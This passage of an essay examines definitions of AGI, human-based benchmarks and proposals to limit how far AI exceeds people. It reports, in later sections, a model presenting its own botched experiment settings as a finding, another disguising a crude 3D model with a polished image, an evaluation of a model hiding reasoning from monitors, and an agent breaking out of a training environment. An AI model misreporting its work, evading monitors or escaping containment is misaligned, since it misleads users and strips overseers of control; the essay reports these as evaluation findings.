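He may be right, but the claim is hard to test because people cannot list tasks they cannot imagine. LeCun's example of the shuffled optic nerve, however, describes a definite task. He thinks the brain's mostly local wiring would keep it from recovering the picture. But neighbouring points usually have similar brightness, so a program could compare the signals from different fibres to work out which belong together and put them back in order. The patient could therefore use a computer to solve a problem that their own visual system could not.

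LeCun also makes a counting argument. Suppose each of the million fibres from one eye is either on or off, and the brain has to decide whether the input belongs to a certain category. A rule for deciding this assigns a yes or a no to every possible input. Two fibres allow four inputs, and so 2⁴ = 16 rules. A million fibres allow 2^1,000,000 inputs, and so 2^(2^1,000,000) rules. In the interview, LeCun gives 2^1,000,000 as the number of rules as well as inputs, which understates his case. The visual cortex can compute only a tiny fraction of these rules.

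The same is true of every machine. If a brain or a computer stores what it has learned in *n* bits, it can be in at most 2^*n* states, and so can learn at most 2^*n* rules. To cover every rule for a million fibres, *n* would have to be about 10^301,030, but the visible universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. The counting argument shows that nothing anyone could build is general, and it gives no reason to think that people are more specialised than machines. The optic nerve example is better evidence that people are more specialised, because some machines would cope with the shuffling of its fibres and a brain probably would not.

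### Human-level AI and general AI

Yampolskiy concludes that human-level AI and AGI are different. In one thought experiment, a company invites a customer to try its new AI. The AI cannot multiply 317 by 913 or memorise the customer's phone number. The developers explain that it has human-level intelligence and most people could not do the multiplication either. The customer is surprised, presumably because people expect a generally intelligent machine to do anything an ordinary computer can do.

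Yampolskiy argues that an agent is general only if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. Machines can learn some things that no person can, so by this standard people are not general. He applies the same reasoning to animals. People cannot learn to speak animal "languages" and animals cannot learn chess, so neither group's abilities include all of the other's.

The conclusion follows from the definition, but the definition may be too strict for anything to satisfy. In some environments the first move determines the outcome, and no agent can choose the best first move in all of them. Yampolskiy would have to exclude such environments.

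His candidate for a general agent is a system that combines many specialised programs and chooses between them. He thinks such a system, built from the programs of 2020, would already have outperformed any individual person on average across all possible problems. He also says the no-free-lunch theorem would not apply to it, because it could pick the right program for each problem. But a program that picks other programs is still a program, so the theorem covers it too. Picking well would be a great advantage in the real world, where the theorem's assumptions do not hold. Most of the system's intelligence would then seem to lie in the part that picks the programs.

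### Hassabis's reply to LeCun

Yann LeCun said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and that people's belief in their own generality is "simply an illusion". In December 2025, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he argued that the human brain is approximately a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and that such a system could in theory learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data.

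Someone with enough paper and patience could carry out every step of a random-number generator, or even of AlphaFold. But so could an old laptop with enough extra memory, and nobody thinks that makes the laptop intelligent. Turing showed that a single machine can run any program it is given. Hassabis's argument also requires that brains can learn the programs for themselves, which Turing's result does not show.

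Extra time does not help with every task. Someone who takes a year to work out that a building is on fire has failed, even if their reasoning is sound. A Turing machine cannot produce true randomness however long it runs, because it follows fixed rules, but a person can produce it by rolling a die.

Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, similarly reply that even if brains are roughly equivalent to Turing machines, limits on memory, time and attention let people handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Hassabis accepts that finite systems specialise, so the two sides disagree more about whether to call human abilities general than about what people can do.

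Hassabis made a better argument in response to LeCun's claim that people are terrible at chess because they cannot keep enough possible continuations in memory. He said it was amazing that people had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Goldfeder and colleagues say that people adapt superbly within the range of tasks they evolved to deal with. If that range includes designing airliners, it seems strange to call it "specialised". However, inventing science and the 747 took many people, many tools and, in the case of science, many centuries.

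### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to replace the goal of AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which covers useful tasks that people cannot do. They measure success by how fast a system learns. The random-number program and the smoke detector get no credit, as under Chollet's definition, but a system that could quickly learn to do the same tasks would get some.

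The proposal does not require a single system to be good at everything. Goldfeder and colleagues expect specialized systems to outperform general ones, because a system with limited computing power has less of it for each task when it covers more tasks. They see no reason why the AI that predicts protein shapes should also fold laundry.

Goldfeder and colleagues reject other definitions for failing at least one of three requirements: a goal should be feasible, consistent and possible to assess. They call Hendrycks and colleagues' definition inconsistent because it is supposed to be about general intelligence but covers only human abilities. They call Legg and Hutter's infeasible because no finite system could be strong in every computable environment. This criticism seems unfair, since Legg and Hutter offer a scale, and a scale can be useful even if nothing reaches the top. OpenAI defines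 AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Goldfeder and colleagues discuss this definition twice and find a different fault each time. In one of those discussions, they credit it to Morris and colleagues, who only quote it.

Their own definition has trouble with the third requirement. Researchers can time how fast a system learns a given task, but they also have to agree on which tasks to give it. Outside the human range, only tasks with "utility" count, and Goldfeder and colleagues leave others to define that term. Random digits, for example, are useful to a cryptographer but not to most other people. Two researchers with different ideas of utility could therefore rank the same systems differently, much as rankings under Legg and Hutter's formula can change with the reference machine. The requirement within the human range is also unclear.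 In the paper's summary, a system must be able to learn to beat people at anything important, but in the formal definition, it must be able to do so at any task.

### Chollet's case for human tasks

Chollet agrees with LeCun that human intelligence is specialised, but concludes that definitions should use human intelligence as their reference. In his full definition, intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires skills over a stated scope of tasks, allowing for what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how different the new situations were from earlier ones. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice at tasks nobody prepared them for, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

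Skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can produce it by supplying enough data. Chollet describes a program that stores a huge number of situations from a video game, along with the right move for each. In a new situation, it uses the move stored for the most similar one. With unlimited data from any video game, this program could master that game, but the stored data would not help it with a different one.

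Chollet gives two main reasons for choosing a human scope. First, the value of a scope is subjective, and people would not perceive a system as intelligent if its scope had nothing in common with theirs. Second, a fair test has to allow for what the system already knew. Psychologists have a rough list of what people know from birth, which includes the behavior of objects, the fact that some things act on purpose, small numbers, and basic geometry. A tester can write puzzles that require only this knowledge, but nobody has a similar list for all possible tasks.

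These are good reasons to start with tasks that people can do, but weaker reasons to use only those. People's values may determine which tasks are worth testing, but people value many things they cannot do. For example, nobody could predict the shapes of proteins unaided, but biologists spent decades working on the problem because the answers mattered to them. The task was also easy to score, because they could check any prediction against shapes measured in the laboratory.

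Chollet also admits that people have a poor record of recognising intelligence in anything unlike themselves. They are impressed by animals that use tools, but much less by the octopus's very complex and adaptable camouflage. This makes a human scope look like a less neutral starting point.

Chollet later suggested a practical test for AGI. As *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes it, AGI will have arrived when nobody can create new tests that are easy for people but impossible for AI. The same test can be reversed by asking whether anybody can create tests that are easy for computers but impossible for people. Anyone can, for example by asking for a million random digits within a few hours, and this will probably always be possible. By that standard, people will never be as general as computers. Chollet could reply that somebody has to write a new program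 for each of these tests, whereas a person can take on a new kind of puzzle without one. That is a good reply to the claim that computers in general are intelligent, but it does not apply to a system that writes its own programs.

### A score based on human abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues turn the human reference into a score from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI. The score has ten equally weighted components drawn from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from more than a century of factor analysis of mental tests.

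| Component | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

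Models have improved a great deal since GPT-5, but in August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two scores on their project page.

The method is good at showing what a system lacks. An ordinary exam would not have revealed that GPT-5, which could do university mathematics, could not store a new memory for later. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total score can hide such gaps, since a system could score 90% and still have complete amnesia.

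The score shows much less about how far a system exceeds human ability. Both models earned the full 1% for reading speed, and would have earned no more if they had read a thousand times faster. None of the ten components covers staying alert for hours or being unpredictable, though the descriptions of reasoning and working memory mention attention.

Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that some unusual strengths hide weaknesses. A language model can keep the code of an entire program in view at once, which no person can do, and developers use this to make up for the model's inability to form lasting memories. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" that create an illusion of generality. They argue that this one uses a lot of computation and will fail on tasks that require weeks of accumulated experience. That prediction of failure can be tested. If it proved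 wrong, and the workaround did everything that human memory does, it would be hard to justify a score of zero merely because people do it differently.

### Schemes that leave some room

Two frameworks from Google DeepMind compare AI systems with people but also mention abilities that people lack. In the scale by Morris and colleagues, the top level for general systems is artificial superintelligence, which can include skills that no human has. Their examples are decoding thoughts from brain signals, making very accurate predictions from large amounts of data, and communicating with animals. They reason that a system with such a skill outperforms everyone because people cannot do the task at all.

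This is a simple way to include non-human skills, but it includes them only at the highest level. A system that was average at everything else would be a "Competent AGI" whether or not it could talk to whales. The same reasoning also applies to simple devices, since a smoke detector that monitors the air continuously for a month outperforms everyone by definition too. Morris and colleagues avoid calling such devices superhuman AI by placing ordinary software at level zero. But their first principle is that only a system's capabilities matter, not the processes behind them, and it is hard to see how capabilities alone could put a calculator at level zero and a chess program at level five.

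The 2026 framework *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* includes attention as one of its ten faculties. The abilities listed under attention include sustained attention, the ability to stay focused on relevant information over time. The framework therefore covers the kind of task that Mackworth studied, although it says that good tests of attention for AI are still largely missing.

A system's score for each faculty is the percentage of people it outperforms in a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. This would work well for a task such as keeping watch for two hours. If the task were much longer, a system that lasted a week would get the same top score as one that lasted a year, because both would outlast everyone in the sample.

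The framework in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* includes one ability that humans lack. People take in text through their eyes, ears or fingertips, but a language model receives it directly as tokens. The framework lists this as a separate kind of perception but still uses a human standard, under which an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it. It has no standard yet for other abilities that people lack, such as sensing distance with laser pulses, and leaves that problem to future versions.

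Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence as superhuman ability across virtually all tasks "of human interest and activity". Human interest covers more than human ability, because people want to know the shapes of proteins, next month's weather and whether a building is on fire even when they cannot find out unaided. A definition based on interest still refers to people, as Chollet wants, but it can include tasks they cannot do. It would exclude only tasks that nobody cares about, such as the strange games that make up most of Legg and Hutter's environments.

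### Ayumu and the students

Animals offer a way to test these ideas, because people have been comparing their minds with those of animals for much longer than with machines. In 2007, Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa of Kyoto University reported on a young chimpanzee called Ayumu, who had learned to touch numerals on a screen in ascending order. In the hardest version of the task, five numerals appeared for about a fifth of a second before white squares covered them. Ayumu then touched the squares in the right order about 80% of the time, compared with about 40% for university students.

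This looked like a mental ability in which a chimpanzee surpassed people. But Ayumu had practised such tasks extensively, and the students had not. In 2009, Alan Silberberg and David Kearns found that people who practised too became as accurate as Ayumu. As with the retinal photographs and Neuringer's students, an apparent limit of the human mind was partly a lack of training.

The task also measures more than memory. *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees* reports that chimpanzees did worse as the number of numerals increased, even when the numerals stayed visible. Some of their mistakes in the memory version must therefore have come from difficulty ordering the numerals. Researchers need to test both versions to find out how many of the mistakes are due to memory.

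Researchers can also make the opposite mistake of overrating people. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this "anthropofabulation" and warns against judging animals by an inflated picture of what people do. For example, a sceptic may deny that an animal understands something because it relies on simple cues, without checking whether people rely on the same cues. Buckner has since applied the warning to AI. Someone might say that a language model does not understand randomness because it keeps choosing 7 when asked for a random number, and forget that people have the same habit.

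Buckner's warning applies to any definition that uses people as its standard. Hendrycks and colleagues refer to a well-educated adult, but explain that a score of 100% represents someone who has mastered every tested ability. Many graduates would presumably score lower, though the paper gives no human scores. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* says that earlier frameworks lack robust comparisons with people, and its plan to give a large sample of people the same tasks under the same conditions is a good remedy. Such a comparison would also have prevented the premature conclusion about Ayumu, if the people had been allowed to practise.

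Suppose, though, that no amount of practice had helped the students. Ayumu would then have had a better memory for numerals than any human. Most people would have accepted this as a fact about his intelligence, because tests of human intelligence include short-term memory, though they would not have concluded that he was more intelligent than people overall. Yet hardly anyone counts a dolphin's ability to detect tones for five days without a break, or a bat's ability to find its way by echoes, as intelligence. People seem willing to count an ability when an animal has more of it than humans do, but not when humans lack it. It is hard to find a principle behind this, other than that the first kind of ability is familiar.

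### Learning a skill and knowing when to use it

A middle position holds that a single skill people lack is not intelligence, but that the ability to learn such skills is, and so is the ability to recognise when they are needed. Several people on both sides already accept part of this view. In The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"*, LeCun says real intelligence shows in solving new problems without prior training, not in accumulated knowledge or skills. Chollet regards skill as only the product of intelligence. Morris and colleagues require a general system to be able to learn new skills and to know when to ask for help.

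The middle position gives sensible answers about the opening examples. A random-number program and a smoke detector show no intelligence, but an agent shows some if it works out when to use one. For example, it might notice that its opponent is predicting its moves and start choosing them with a random-number generator, or realise that it should protect a building by installing a smoke detector instead of checking every room itself.

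However, people are also good at choosing suitable tools, so a definition based entirely on human abilities could include this skill. If the middle position included nothing more, it would be a version of the human reference.

A definition that includes abilities humans lack would cover learning that people can't do, at least without help. Google's networks learned to tell men's retinas from women's using more images than anyone could study carefully in a lifetime, and a suitable network could learn to see using signals from an optic nerve whose fibers had been shuffled. A test limited to what people can learn would leave out this kind of learning.

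Learning one skill beyond human ability is not enough, or AlphaZero would count as highly intelligent, although it could learn only board games. The ability to learn must also be broad. Testers still have to choose which tasks to include, but the choice is less difficult because they can sample many unfamiliar tasks without deciding exactly how much each is worth.

A definition also cannot ignore skills altogether. Working memory is a skill of sorts, and people with more of it tend to reason better because they can keep more of a problem in mind. Similarly, an AI system that never lost concentration might finish long projects that a more distractible system would abandon, even if both learned equally fast. There is a stronger case for counting a non-human skill as part of intelligence if it helps with nearly everything else than if it has only one narrow use.

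One could test the middle position by giving a system several unfamiliar tasks that nobody can do unaided, along with some general tools and limited practice, and scoring it on how quickly it reaches a useful level. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends that people in comparison studies have the same tools as the AI. With a laptop and a few months, people might do quite well, since they have already invented tools for such tasks, including the random-number generator, the smoke detector and AlphaFold. The achievements that Hassabis cites against LeCun are largely of this kind, because people who could not fly or calculate quickly built machines that could.

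The test would still contain only tasks that somebody had thought of, which was LeCun's original complaint. Hardly any tester would have included telling men's retinas from women's before a network did it.

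## What human-based definitions lead people to expect of advanced AI

People use definitions of AGI to picture systems that do not exist yet. A definition that requires a machine to have every ability on a list of human abilities makes three expectations natural. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 counts against all three, though there is some reason to hold each. The first is that AI will at some point be much like a person. The second is that a machine good at what people find hard will also be good at what they find easy. The third is that tests with human scores for comparison will reveal everything important.

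### A stage of being like a person

Hassabis, quoted by Goldfeder and colleagues, describes AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". Such a system would not be much like a person, because machines do not reach human level at everything at once. Suppose AI reaches it at mathematics this year, at programming in two years and at graphic design in five. By the time it matches people at all three, it will have had five years to surpass them at mathematics.

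Software also has some advantages from the start. It can run on faster computers, anyone who has it can copy it, and it can search a long text very reliably. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 96.3% on a test that hides eight similar passages in a conversation of 512,000 to a million tokens and asks for a particular one. A person would need roughly 25 to 50 hours just to read that much. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new model took 30 hours to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a computer can check line by line.

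In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways a system could exceed human intelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, it would finish a year's work in 53 minutes. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing group. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter, in the way that people are smarter than other animals. Unlike a speed superintelligence, it could have abilities that people lack altogether.

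Yampolskiy argues that an AGI could achieve all three, and concludes that AGI and superintelligence are the same thing. He adds that this settles the debate about how quickly AI would go from human level to superintelligence, because the change would be sudden if there were no gap between them.

The conclusion depends on his definition of a general agent as one that can learn anything another agent can learn. Such an agent could learn things no person can, so it is superhuman by definition. Under most other definitions, an AGI only has to match people, which leaves open whether it could do more.

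Even under Yampolskiy's definition, being able to learn something is different from having learned it. A medical student may be able to learn surgery but can't yet operate safely. Bostrom similarly distinguished what a system can do directly from what it could do after building a better system. He thought the three forms of superintelligence could eventually achieve the same things, since each could build the others, but he did not think they could all do the same things straight away. How long the building would take depends on computers, experiments and money, and can't be worked out from a definition.

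AI systems are also limited in how fast they can work and how many copies can run. On a test of using ordinary computer programs, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task, down from 75 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A system could match people at everything and still be slow or expensive to run.

Copies help most if they make different mistakes. If nine people each have a 70% chance of answering correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. Nine copies that always agree will be right 70% of the time. In the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, freelance work by AI agents improved when a second agent criticised each draft. But an AI agent acting as the final judge accepted 17.9% of one model's projects, while human judges accepted 6.25%. The researchers think the judge could not operate professional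 software well enough to find the faults, a weakness it shared with the agents it was judging.

It is more reasonable to expect AI to go through a human-like stage in its effects than in its abilities. If an AI system does nine-tenths of a project instantly and a person has to do the rest, the project will still take a tenth of its original time, however capable the system is. An AI that is far ahead of people in some ways and behind in others could therefore change a workplace about as much as a few good colleagues would, at least until people no longer have to do part of the work.

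### Hard tasks and easy ones

A person who can do research mathematics can nearly always plan a small project and notice when a chart is too cluttered. Tests of GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026, show that this does not hold for machines.

| Test | What the score measures | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level problems solved | 97.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Efficiency in unfamiliar puzzle games | 99.9% |
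| Epoch's own work | Share of a staff member's criteria met | 65% |
| Remote Labor Index | Projects at least as good as a professional's | about 21% |

The mathematics problems can take specialists weeks. The third row comes from the research group Epoch AI, which gave models some of its own routine tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research, and judged their work as it would an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) stresses that 65% is a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

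Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra led Epoch's index of general capabilities with about the same score, but Fable met 17 percentage points more of the criteria on the tasks.

No model passed partly because of how Epoch chooses its tasks. Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch drops every task that a model can do, only tasks that no model can do will remain. The finding is still good evidence that excellence at mathematics does not guarantee competence at office work, but it doesn't show much about what share of office work AI can do.

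The Remote Labor Index is better for that purpose. It gives AI agents real freelance projects, and human judges compare the results with what a paid professional delivered. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone, and another wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index appeared in October 2025. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November 2026. At that rate, the current gap between mathematics and freelance work may close soon.

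The cause of the gap is less clear. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Yampolskiy quotes, compared human abilities to a landscape that slowly floods as machines improve. Arithmetic and memorisation lie in the lowlands, chess and theorem-proving in the foothills, and movement and social interaction on the peaks. Moravec argued that people are strongest at what their ancestors needed to survive, so machines catch up there last. Abilities that people lack would lie below the lowlands, so machines would have acquired them long ago.

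The image fits models' success at mathematics but not their weakness at planning pilot experiments and designing charts, since evolution did not prepare people for those tasks either. Hong and colleagues found that models did better at clearly defined tasks than at those requiring judgement. A developer can check millions of mathematical answers automatically and reward a model for the right ones, but judging a research plan takes an experienced person. How easily a developer can check the results may therefore predict a model's performance better than how hard people find the task. This would also explain the results on ARC-AGI-3, which people find fairly easy. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on it, and GPT-6 Astra almost completely solved it.

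The time a person needs for a task is another poor guide to what AI can do. The Center for AI Safety found that AI agents succeeded about as often on projects that had taken professionals a long time as on short ones. The agents could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. Within software engineering, longer tasks do tend to be harder for AI. How hard a task is for people seems to indicate how hard it is for AI when the tasks are of one kind, but not when they are as varied as freelance work.

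Models also differ from each other in ways that one overall score hides. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 for mathematics on Epoch's index but 164 for software engineering, below Fable 5.1's 167. The scholar Ethan Mollick has called Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). By a strict human-based definition, a jagged system is not an AGI until its weakest ability reaches human level.

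### What people infer from a right answer

People seem to judge machines by what humans find difficult. In *Human Learning about AI* (2024), Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux proposed that people treat an AI's success at a task that is hard for humans, or its failure at an easy one, as strong evidence about its other abilities. Their laboratory experiments supported this. In a field experiment, people trusted a parenting-advice chatbot less after a wrong answer that no sensible person would have given than after an equally uninformative answer that seemed more reasonable.

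Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan studied the same habit in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). They collected about 19,000 judgements of whether someone who had got one question right or wrong would get another right. These inferences followed consistent patterns but often failed for language models. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to give it, because its good answers had made people too confident about its other answers.

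These experiments concern particular questions, not what the public expects of AGI, and they used models that are now old. They also do not show that human-based definitions cause people to judge machines this way. People probably do so because it works so well with other people, and human-based definitions may appeal to them for the same reason.

### Tests that run out

A ceiling effect occurs when a test is too easy to distinguish between those who take it. Suppose one system gets 98% of a certain kind of question right and another gets 99.9%. The first makes 20 times as many mistakes, which would matter a great deal in a hospital. But on a test of 50 such questions, the first has a 36% chance of a perfect score and the second has a 95% chance. If both get perfect scores, the test doesn't show which is better.

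OpenAI's cybersecurity results include a likely example. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5%. On a new version with flaws from the previous three months, Astra scored 39% and Sol 5.5%. OpenAI made the new version because models might have seen the older flaws in training, which could account for part of the change. But the old test could not have shown a sevenfold difference, because Astra had already scored 100%.

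Human baselines can create a ceiling even when the tasks are hard. The Remote Labor Index counts a project as a success if the agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's. A system that matched professionals on every project would score 100%, and so would one whose work was much better. Calling a result "human parity" likewise doesn't show how far a system could exceed human performance.

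Harder questions can test AI systems only as long as people can write and mark them. Researchers can test systems beyond that point with open problems. For example, mathematicians want to know the smallest distance within which infinitely many pairs of prime numbers occur. For more than a decade, the best proven upper bound was 246. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently reduced it to 240, and OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra then helped reduce it to 186. Such a result measures how far a system has gone beyond people, and people can check it. This comparison is possible because people had already made progress on the problem.

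If no person has an ability, there is no human baseline and often no test. Yampolskiy compares researchers to a drunk man who looks for his keys under a street lamp because the light is better there. Someone has to suspect that a machine has an ability before anyone will test for it.

Developers sometimes suspect a danger that has no human baseline and test for it. OpenAI asked GPT-6 Astra to hide its reasoning from the systems that monitor what it writes while working on a problem. There is no human score for this, because people do not think by producing text that others can inspect. Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because it could solve problems with fewer written steps, although it still struggled to conceal the reasoning that complex tasks require. Tests like this do not need a human baseline, but they depend on somebody having thought of the danger.

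A high average over human abilities is also a poor warning sign, because an AI can become dangerous before it reaches one. Yampolskiy points out that an AI can be dangerous without being general if it exceeds people in a few strategic areas. GPT-6 Astra reached the level OpenAI calls "Critical" in cybersecurity and found two previously unknown software flaws during a test, but it could not complete Epoch's routine tasks to an acceptable standard.

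### Limiting how far AI exceeds people

The lack of a scale beyond human level is now a practical problem. In *Does intelligence need a hard cap?*, Newton (2026) describes a growing push to limit how smart a model may be, which people discussed at a conference in Berkeley in October 2026. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed such limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

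Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that under the proposal, AI companies would agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes Altman as saying that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increases and "as human capabilities grow". Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it.

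A limit on how far AI exceeds people requires a scale that includes people and continues beyond them. IQ includes people but stops near the best of them. Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". That scale continues well beyond human performance, but a person's place on it means very little. A weak language model could already predict text better than people in 2022, so by this measure AI exceeded people before ChatGPT existed. Perplexity could still be used to compare successive models, but the limit would then be relative to earlier models, not people.

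One could instead measure a system by how many experts it would take to match it, and how long they would have to work. Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence in roughly this way. The measure would work for a large programming project, which more people can finish sooner, but not for a task that no number of unaided people can do. It would also be unreliable for tasks where one good idea helps more than a thousand extra people would.

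Brock (2026) objects in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* that nobody has shown that intelligence comes in amounts. The table of GPT-6 Astra's results partly supports this objection, since the model is far above most people in one row and below a competent freelancer in another. But a safety limit does not have to measure intelligence as a whole. The proposal's first threshold depends on whether people can still monitor what models do. This threshold compares the system with its human supervisors, and developers can test it directly, as OpenAI did with Astra.

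The more serious gaps are practical. Constantin notes that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that did not. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh if companies have to prove that their safeguards work before going further. Constantin also reports that OpenAI says it halted work on its strongest models in September when an agent broke out of a training environment, so a company can stop when it wants to. But without a specified limit or an enforcer, each company would decide for itself whether it had reached one.

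### Expecting a calculator

Some people make the opposite mistake and expect AI to have the strengths of older machines. The customer in Yampolskiy's thought experiment is astonished that an AI cannot multiply three-digit numbers, because every calculator can. A calculator is exact, gives the same answer every time and shows an error message when it cannot answer. Language models do not automatically have any of these properties, and most of them cannot pick a random digit fairly without outside code.

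The lack of an error message when an AI system fails may cause the most trouble. One freelance project in the Remote Labor Index asked for a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and a realistic picture made from it. GPT-5.5 built a crude model without any surface detail, then used an image generator to produce an attractive picture. Someone who trusted the picture as they would a calculator's display would have assumed that the 3D model was as good. Newer systems mislead users in this way less often. On OpenAI's own test for false statements of this general kind, GPT-5.6 Sol made them 12.2% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 4.2%.

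Expecting perfection can also make people reject a machine that is better than the alternative. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to bet on either a statistical formula or a human forecaster in tasks such as predicting how well business students would do. People who had seen the formula make mistakes were less willing to bet on it, even if they had also seen it outperform the human. They seem to have been less tolerant of errors from a machine than from a person.

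### The case for a human standard

Human-based definitions have strong practical advantages. They track the effects of AI on work, because jobs consist of things people can do. In 2005, the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed that a human-level system should be able to do the tasks "for which humans get paid" (quoted in Goldfeder et al.). An employer deciding whether to automate a job needs to know whether a system can do those tasks, and would learn nothing useful from a score over all computable environments.

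It is easier to check whether AI meets a human-based definition. A client already knows what an acceptable floor plan looks like, and the Remote Labor Index has a professional's version of every project to compare with the agent's. Epoch only had to apply its existing standards for employees to machines. Hong and colleagues partly blame the gap between test scores and economic effects on benchmarks that compare AI with earlier AI rather than with people. The best evidence that mathematical brilliance does not guarantee ordinary competence therefore comes from tests with a human standard.

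Checking is costly, however, because the automated judge makes mistakes and the Remote Labor Index still needs people who can open each file in the right program and inspect it as a client would. Businesses also pay for work that people cannot do, such as screening millions of card payments for fraud within seconds. A definition based on what people get paid for would leave out that work, even though banks rely on it.
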